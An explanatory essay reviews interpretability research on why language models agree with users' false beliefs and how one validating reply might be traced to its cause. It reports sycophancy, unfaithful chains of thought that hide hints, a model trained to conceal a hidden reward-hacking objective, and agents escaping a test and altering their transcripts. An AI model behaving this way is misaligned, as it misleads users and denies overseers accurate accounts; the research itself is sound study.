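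This explanation fits the main results, but the heads don't always behave this way. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false belief in Pandey's test, and silencing its shared heads lowered its agreement by 61 percentage points. In another experiment, Pandey switched off all of Gemma-2-2B's attention heads and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. Restoring just two returned agreement to its normal level. A model with almost no working attention is badly damaged, so this result may tell us little about how the model normally works. Still, the same heads seem able to increase agreement in one setting and reduce it in another.

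Neither team has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so in Gemma-2-9B, which both studies included, by finding both groups of heads on the same questions. If the explanation is right, removing the opinion heads should lower agreement and removing the error-sensitive heads should raise it.

### Training that improves behaviour but leaves the circuit in place

Pandey describes Meta's Llama-3.3-70B as the same base model as the earlier Llama-3.1-70B, with updated post-training. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% to 3.5% between the two. The overlap between heads changed much less, with the two tasks sharing 57 of their 72 highest-ranked heads in the older model and 51 in the newer one.

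In each model's residual stream, Pandey also removed the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones. This raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3. Pandey concludes that the new training masked the circuit without removing it, and warns that the improvement could be fragile if some prompts bring the old behaviour back.

The figures can also be read more hopefully. If the shared heads help a model notice errors, we would want them to survive training. After Pandey's intervention, Llama 3.3 still agreed with false beliefs less often than Llama 3.1 (about 30% of the time, compared with about 50%), so removing the signal undid only part of the improvement. An ordinary user can't remove a direction from a model's activations, and Pandey didn't test whether any prompt has a similar effect.

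The circuit also persisted when training made a model more sycophantic. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral, yet the correlation between head rankings on the two tasks was almost the same in both models. Finding the circuit in a model is therefore weak evidence of how often the model will agree with false beliefs.

### What it means to say that a model "knows"

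To check whether a model knows the correct answer, researchers usually ask it a neutral version of the question. This tests the model in a different conversation, so it doesn't show that the correct answer is active while the model agrees with the user. According to Chen and colleagues' account of stated opinions, it may not be.

Pandey uses "knowing" to mean that a model's activations differ between true and false claims and that this difference affects the reply. Pandey explicitly makes no claim about awareness or intent. The signal is clearer in some models than in others. A probe trained on users' right and wrong claims also distinguished true statements from false ones, with a score of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B but only 0.61 in the smallest Qwen model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

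Vennemeyer and colleagues offer separate evidence that models distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. They calculated directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in Qwen3-30B and compared them by cosine, which is 1 for matching directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers, the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, so the model represented agreement similarly whether or not the user was right. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the largest change in the other two behaviours averaged about one point.

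If the model had not detected the error, the two kinds of agreement should have looked alike throughout. But the unsteered model almost never agreed with the false claims in this dataset, most of which were simple sums and facts, so the researchers seem to have supplied the sycophantic replies themselves. The separation may therefore show that a model detects a false sentence already in the text, rather than that it detects the error while generating one.

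Someone who knows the truth but agrees with a false belief to please another person would give a different answer in private. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested whether models do the same. They told four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, that their score depended only on being correct. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The team also checked that the models understood who would see the answer.

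This result makes it less likely that these models were withholding a correct answer to win approval. Both this result and the finding that an opinion affects retrieval before any answer is ready fit the team's view that models give users' claims too much weight as evidence. But the experiment doesn't rule out approval as the original cause, because a model could have learned to agree during training on approval and kept doing so when no user was watching.

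In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the team set to zero the 1,000 weights that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when the corrections were right. When the team searched separately for the weights behind accepting valid corrections, about a third of the 1,000 appeared again. By comparison, two searches for sycophancy weights with different random samples shared 70 to 85% of their weights, so the overlap between sycophancy and valid updating is real but partial.

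Chen and colleagues found that ablating opinion heads left accuracy on plain questions largely intact, but they did not test whether the model could still learn from a user who was right. A developer would need to know this before using the method in a product, because the opinion heads may carry correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

### Larger models

Researchers have located these components most clearly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey replaced the output of the 57 shared heads with their average output. Agreement rose by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17, so there was no clear effect. Other interventions on the same heads did have an effect, including patching in their output from prompts where the user was right.

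Pandey's explanation is that large models have backups. The shared heads are only about 1% of the model's 5,120 heads, and others may do the same work when these fail. The pattern that Pandey interprets as detection followed by override also disappeared at this size. Instead, the difference between resisting and giving in grew steadily until the last layer. A large model may use many components at once to do what a small model does in a sequence of steps.

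The effect of restoring attention heads depends on more than a model's size. Restoring four heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, but restoring ten in Gemma-2-9B still left a sycophancy rate of 23%. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the commercial chatbots that most people use.

### From quiz questions to personal conversations

Most of this research uses short questions with one correct answer. Pandey also tested contested opinions, such as the claim that pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads were important, but their output pointed in a different direction, which had a cosine similarity of less than 0.14 with the direction for factual correctness. Silencing the heads had small effects that differed between models, lowering agreement by 6.5 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and slightly raising it in Gemma-2-2B. A method that reduces agreement with false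 trivia might therefore do nothing about excessive agreement with a user's tastes or values.

Many of the beliefs that worry people fit neither category. Whether the neighbours are signalling with their porch light is a factual question, but a model can't retrieve the answer as it can retrieve the capital of Australia. It would have to judge that the evidence is poor. None of these experiments tests whether a model computes a signal for "this is unsupported", as it seems to for "this is false".

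Praise also appears to be separate from agreement. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' results, the direction for praise had a cosine of less than 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement in every layer, and steering it left agreement almost unchanged. In one of Genadi and colleagues' examples, a steered model praised the user without changing its answer. It wrote "You are absolutely correct to question me!", apologised, and then repeated its correct answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad likewise found no consistent evidence that agreement with false facts shares a mechanism with excessive validation of people's feelings and moral views. Jain and colleagues found that their three hypothesised modes of sycophancy emerge at different stages of processing and use different attention heads.

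A few experiments come closer to ordinary conversation. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, identified features in a model's activations that reflect whether its text is addressed to someone. They did this by comparing, for example, the model's responses when told to reply to a user with its responses when told to continue a text. They then strengthened or weakened these features while the model answered posts from the forum about personal quarrels. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, strengthening one of these features raised the score for validating the poster from 0.50 to 0.81, and weakening it lowered the score to 0.41. Strengthening it also made the model change its position sooner in debates.

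The same kind of steering barely affected the validation score of the base version of Gemma. Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training links the sense of having an addressee to the habit of pleasing them. The difference between base and post-trained models was less clear for Llama, where weakening a similar feature in the base model cut the rate at which it abandoned correct answers from 48% to 29%. The team also trained a base model on conversations in which the other speaker was always called John. The model was about as sycophantic towards speakers whose names had not appeared in training as it was towards John, so the habit did not depend on who the addressee was.

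Vennemeyer and colleagues tested their directions on conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption for up to five turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging the assumption about a quarter of a turn earlier on average. This is the expected effect, but it is small, and five turns are far fewer than in the long exchanges in which delusions have grown. Researchers haven't traced how these signals change when a user repeats a belief for weeks, perhaps to a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions.

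### Why the mechanism doesn't identify the training signal

These studies show how a model computes agreement, but they don't identify which training signal taught it to agree. The most relevant evidence comes from comparing base models with the versions trained from them. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten most important opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B's chat version were also among the top ten in its base version. The ten strongest opinion heads in the chat version had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the heads that retrieve answers had almost exactly the same effect in both.

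Pretraining therefore seems to have produced the basic mechanism, and later training amplified the part that carries opinions. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the steps within that later training, which include supervised fine-tuning and several rounds of learning from preferences. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of model internals mostly examined a single finished model, which makes it even harder to identify the stage responsible.

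An experiment by Pandey shows that researchers may learn little about training from the mechanism, even when they know the training signal. Pandey used DPO to teach one copy of Mistral-7B to correct users who were wrong and agree with those who were right. A second copy was trained on the same prompts, but with the preferred and rejected responses randomly shuffled. The first copy's agreement with false beliefs fell from 28% to 2%. Pandey then measured how well a probe trained on users' claims could detect false statements in each copy. The probe scored 0.836 on the first copy and 0.843 on the second, compared with 0.844 before training. A researcher with only those scores could not have told which copy had learned to stop agreeing with false beliefs.

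## Why one validating response is hard to explain

Suppose a man spends three weeks developing a theory of gravity in one long conversation with a chatbot. His central equation sets a force equal to an energy, which can't be right because the two have different units. Near the end he asks for an honest opinion, and the chatbot tells him the theory is a breakthrough. When he later learns of the mistake, he wants to know why the chatbot didn't point it out.

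Studies of training and of model internals describe tendencies across thousands of responses. To explain a single validating response, an investigator would have to work out what led the model to validate the user in that conversation.

### Seven possible causes

The model may have failed to detect the error, or it may have computed a signal that the equation was wrong and agreed anyway. Pandey interprets sycophancy in open models in the second way.

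Other possible causes lie in the text the model received. Early in the chat, the man may have asked it to play an admiring colleague, and it may never have stopped. The chatbot's memory may contain a note from an earlier conversation saying that he is a physicist. The system prompt may tell the model to be encouraging. Each reply may have been a little more enthusiastic than the one before. Alternatively, training may have given the model a general habit of agreeing.

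| Possible cause | Test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Show the equation to the same model many times in new chats, with no opinion attached, and count how often it finds the error | Anyone who can still use that version of the model |
| Overridden error signal | Record the activations during the reply, look for the signal, then change it and see whether the verdict changes | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
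| Role-play | Delete the request to play a colleague and generate the reply again | Anyone with the transcript and the model |
| Stored memory | Generate the reply again without the saved notes | The developer; the user can approximate it by turning memory off |
| System prompt | Generate the reply again with neutral instructions | The company that wrote the prompt |
| Drift over the conversation | Replace the chatbot's early praise with neutral replies and generate the rest again | Anyone with the transcript and the model |
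| Trained habit of agreeing | Give the same transcript to versions of the model that differ in their training | The developer, or anyone if the checkpoints are public |

The man could try several of these tests himself, but only roughly. In an ordinary app he can't see the system prompt or control the sampling settings, and a router like the one in GPT-5 might send his repeated question to a different model. If the company has retired the model, he can't repeat the conversation at all.

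Several of these causes can also act together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot would call the theory a breakthrough 10% of the time with neither the saved note nor the build-up of praise, 20% of the time with either one alone, and 60% of the time with both. Starting from both, removing either one would lower the rate by 40 points, but removing both would lower it by only 50. There is then no single answer to how much of the reply was due to memory.

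The saved note and a trained habit could both explain the reply, because the note can affect it only through what the model has learned to do with such notes. They are therefore not competing explanations in the way that the note and the system prompt are.

### A resampling test

Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the man's transcript records one of many replies the model could have given. Resampling means generating the reply many times, then changing one thing about the conversation and generating it many times again.

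Imagine that an investigator prepares three versions of the conversation, with the same equation and the same argument for it. In one version the theory belongs to the user. In another, the user says that a stranger posted it online and believes it. In the last, the user asks for an assessment and nobody states a view. The investigator generates 200 replies to each version and counts how many endorse the theory. To keep the example simple, suppose that all the others point out the mismatched units. These results are invented:

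| Version | Replies that endorse the theory |
|---|---|
| The user's own theory | 62% |
| A stranger's theory | 31% |
| No view stated | 8% |

With 200 replies per version, the margins of error are about 4 to 7 percentage points, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The model finds the error 92% of the time when nobody has stated a view, so it can usually detect it. Agreement rises by 23 points when a stranger believes the theory, and by another 31 when the theory is the user's own.

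The percentages also set a minimum for how likely it is that ownership changed the man's particular reply. If the first two versions were run in pairs, with the same random numbers for both members of a pair, 62 of every 100 replies about the user's own theory would endorse it. At most 31 of their partners would do the same, because only 31 replies about the stranger's theory would endorse it. Changing the owner would therefore change the verdict in at least half of the 62 cases. By the same reasoning, removing the stated view would change it in at least 54 of the 62, or 87%. So somebody's stated belief in the theory probably made the difference to the man's reply, though he could be one of the few who would have been told it was a breakthrough anyway.

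A real test would be messier. Messages throughout the three weeks show that the theory is the man's, so changing only the last one would leave the model plenty of evidence that it is his. Rewriting all of them would change other things too, such as how friendly the conversation is. A short version of the chat might not reproduce the behaviour at all. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) reports that reasoning models usually answered correctly when a user only added a wrong suggestion to a single question, which is why its test conversations have five turns.

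Even a perfect version of the test wouldn't identify a cause in training, because all 600 replies come from the same weights. The test shows which features of the conversation the model responds to, but the model could have learned to respond to them from pretraining text, warm fine-tuning examples, users' ratings or a difference between two teacher models. Any of these could produce the same results of 62%, 31% and 8%.

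To study the effect of training, an investigator must keep the conversation fixed and change the model. Suppose the checkpoint from just before preference training gives 37%, 29% and 8%. Ownership of the theory then added 8 points before preference training and 31 after it, so something in that stage made the model more sensitive to whose theory it was. Identifying the cause would require controlled retraining, which only the developer can do for a commercial chatbot.

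### What the model writes about its own reasons

If the man asked the chatbot why it praised his theory, it would probably give a fluent answer, but one written after the fact. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of such follow-up questions. The model can draw conclusions from the whole conversation that it hadn't drawn when it replied, and it may not answer honestly. Sycophancy adds another problem, since a model that agrees too easily may also accept an angry user's explanation of why it went wrong.

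A chain of thought is more likely to explain the reply because the model writes it before the reply. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

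Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. One of the six hints was that a Stanford professor believed a certain wrong answer was correct. This hint changed 2,034 answers, and an AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged relying on it in 53.9% of those cases. The rate was 79.4% for a hint that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

How often the models admit to using the professor's hint depends heavily on what counts as an admission. Young also used a looser method, which first searched for phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of AI judges. By that method, the models acknowledged the hint 97.3% of the time. They nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's view as a reason for their answer. The wording of the hints may also matter. In Young's tests, DeepSeek-R1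 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate Anthropic found. Young gives more explicit hints as one likely reason, along with changes to the model and the grading.

The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the reasoning. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young interprets this difference as suppression, but brevity could also explain it. The models had been told to choose an option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

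In all these studies, researchers planted the cause in advance, so they knew what the reasoning should mention. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Unfaithful reasoning was less common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, but it still occurred.

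If the reasoning behind the reply to the man mentions how hard he has worked, that is a useful lead, and resampling without that detail would show whether it mattered. But the detail could have been decisive even if the reasoning never mentions it. Such leads may also become rarer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

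### Finding the sentence where the reasoning turns

Resampling can also be applied inside a chain of thought. Duszenko restarts a model's reasoning just before a given sentence and just after it, 20 times each, and defines

importance = share of correct answers from just before − share of correct answers from just after.

If 18 of 20 attempts are correct without the sentence and 6 of 20 with it, its importance is 0.6. A sentence that scores at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, meaning it commits the model to the user's wrong answer.

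In Duszenko's example, a user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens where tectonic plates meet. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model's reasoning favours the right answer for four sentences, then in the fifth mentions the destroyed village and leans towards the user's answer.

Duszenko tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using questions that each model got right more than half the time when asked neutrally. Ignorance therefore probably doesn't explain most of the agreement, though a model that is right six times in ten isn't very reliable on that question to begin with. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained an anchor, usually early in the reasoning. The word "user" appeared ten times as often in the anchors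 as in the sentences that committed the model to a correct answer.

"Commits" may be too strong a word. Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in that model's 509 responses, or nearly three per response. The chance of a correct answer can fall by 50 points only twice unless it recovers in between, so the model must often have moved back towards the right answer after an anchor.

Duszenko also trained probes to detect the anchors. They were 55 to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73 to 78% accurate at the anchor itself. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning and is not settled by the prompt. This conclusion is uncertain, because a linear probe on one token can miss information present elsewhere.

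For the man with the theory, the method might identify a sentence such as "He has worked on this for weeks, so I should recognise what he has achieved." This would explain the response more specifically than the resampling test does, but it would not explain why the model wrote that sentence. The method has also only been tried on multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell which answer the model chose.

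### Tracing one answer through the network

Anthropic has traced the computation behind a few answers. Its researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into features, patterns that each tend to stand for something recognisable. They then use an attribution graph to estimate how much each feature contributed to the next word.

A trace from 2025 shows behaviour close to sycophancy. A user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved finding the cosine of a large number and multiplying it by 5, and said they had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. Its written working gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4, and the graph showed that the model had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. A person reading only the working would have taken it for an independent check.

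Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a more recent case in which Claude Opus 4.6 stuck to its own answer. The user asked it to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

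These are real explanations of single responses, and they include steps the model didn't write down. But in both cases the output was a short number. The reply the man received depends on three weeks of text, and the model could have expressed the same verdict in many ways. A graph for the word "breakthrough" might mostly explain why the model chose it over "major advance", rather than why it reached that verdict.

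### Translating activations into text

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 are meant to be easier to read. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description in words. Another copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction. The score is

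1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / variance of the activations),

so 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The paper's autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

One of the paper's cases provides the sort of explanation the man wants. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers guessed that faulty fine-tuning examples had paired translated prompts with replies left in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data. They don't report retraining the model without those examples, so the cause is very plausible but not proved.

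That case was unusually favourable for finding a cause, because the reply was so odd that few kinds of training example could have led to it. Praise for a user's idea is harder to trace, because it could come from almost any part of the training data.

The descriptions also contain false statements at a substantial rate. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, they named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes more than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words more than claims that appear once. They could check these rules only for claims about the text, because no one can look up whether a model "believes" the units are wrong.

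A good score doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in which researchers started an autoencoder's training with entirely implausible statements. The trained autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Training normally starts with Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, so some of the plausibility of a normal autoencoder's statements may come from those guesses.

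Suppose the tool were run on the man's conversation and, just before the verdict, produced a description of a flawed equation and a user emotionally invested in it. That would suggest an overridden error signal, but an investigator would still need to change the activation and see whether the verdict changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of check in another setting, where a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. They changed the description so that even numbers were penalised, turned the edited description back into activations, and found that the model gave odd numbers more often.

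### Searching for a cause that researchers planted

Researchers can test how well such investigations work by planting a cause in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, then had four teams investigate it without telling them what it had done. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

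The objective came from invented documents about a fictional study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The model was sycophantic towards a reward model rather than a user, but the investigators similarly had to work out the cause of odd behaviour they could see.

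Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the hidden objective even without the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But building the autoencoder required the model's weights, and one built at a later layer didn't reveal the objective. Agents that could search the training data did better with only the pretraining documents than with all the data. When they had all of it, they mostly searched the data from later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause, but the documents that pointed to it were in the pretraining data.

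Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can also help. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned open models with the same neurons in their base versions, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models.

These exercises are easier than the man's case in one important respect. Someone had planted a cause, so the organisers could tell whether an investigator had found it. A chatbot's habit of agreeing may have many small causes, and there is no known answer to check an explanation against.

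### Are the tools or the access missing?

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One priority is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, because real incidents have created a need for this. Lindsey reports that tools for turning activations into text have improved but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

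Some researchers are more hopeful about complete understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers gave up on reading them directly because they misinterpreted early evidence. If this is right, investigators would have better parts to work with, but they would still have to find which of a very large number of neurons mattered in one reply.

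Others think the more pressing problem is that nobody gets to examine the model's internals. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), by James Henry, describes how, in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own writing, some of which the agents had altered. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report, and concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had examined its internals.

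Henry accepts that this was partly a technical problem, and quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those involving long chains of thought. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that OpenAI, despite having access to GPT-4o, learned little from its testing about what the April 2025 update was changing inside the model. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but OpenAI's own account of the causes was tentative.

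In the man's case, how much of the difficulty comes from limited access rather than limited scientific knowledge depends on the question. For memory, the system prompt, role-play and drift, the problem is almost entirely access. Someone with the logs and the original model could test all four in an afternoon with existing methods, but the man lacks the saved notes, the hidden instructions and perhaps the model.

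It is harder to tell whether the model detected the mismatched units. The developer could look for a signal that it did, but the methods for finding one are unproven on large models and long conversations.

Finding the cause in training requires both the reward model and earlier checkpoints. An investigator could use the reward model to score the reply the man received against one that pointed out the error, which would show whether training had favoured that kind of praise. They could use the checkpoints to find the stage that made it more likely. But Blank and colleagues had Olmo 3's weights, checkpoints and training data, and still couldn't find particular examples that made it give in. Opening up ChatGPT or Claude would let outsiders start looking for the cause, but they might not find it.

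### Does a fix need a full explanation?

OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 without fully explaining it, as did Fel and colleagues in Olmo 3. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, makes a similar argument from Anthropic's work on models that recognise tests, in which adding a direction to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

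A fix that nobody understands is harder to trust in new situations. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Training against sycophancy could likewise suppress the kinds of agreement that developers measure and leave other kinds in place.

Developers also need an explanation detailed enough to choose the right fix. If the saved note about the man being a physicist caused most of the praise, the company should change how the chatbot uses its memory. Training the model to agree less might also reduce praise in a test, but it could make the model dismissive of people whose theories are sound. Developers could use resampling tests to distinguish a memory problem from a general tendency to agree, without explaining what each neuron does. The company would then need to test the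 repaired chatbot on long conversations that weren't used to design the fix, including some in which the user is right.

None of this would explain why the man's own conversation went as it did. To find out, he would need the company to have kept the model, the saved notes and the instructions in use that day, and to let someone use them. Even then, he could expect at best a probability, such as the 87% in the invented example, that the chatbot would have pointed out his mistake if nobody had said they believed the theory.
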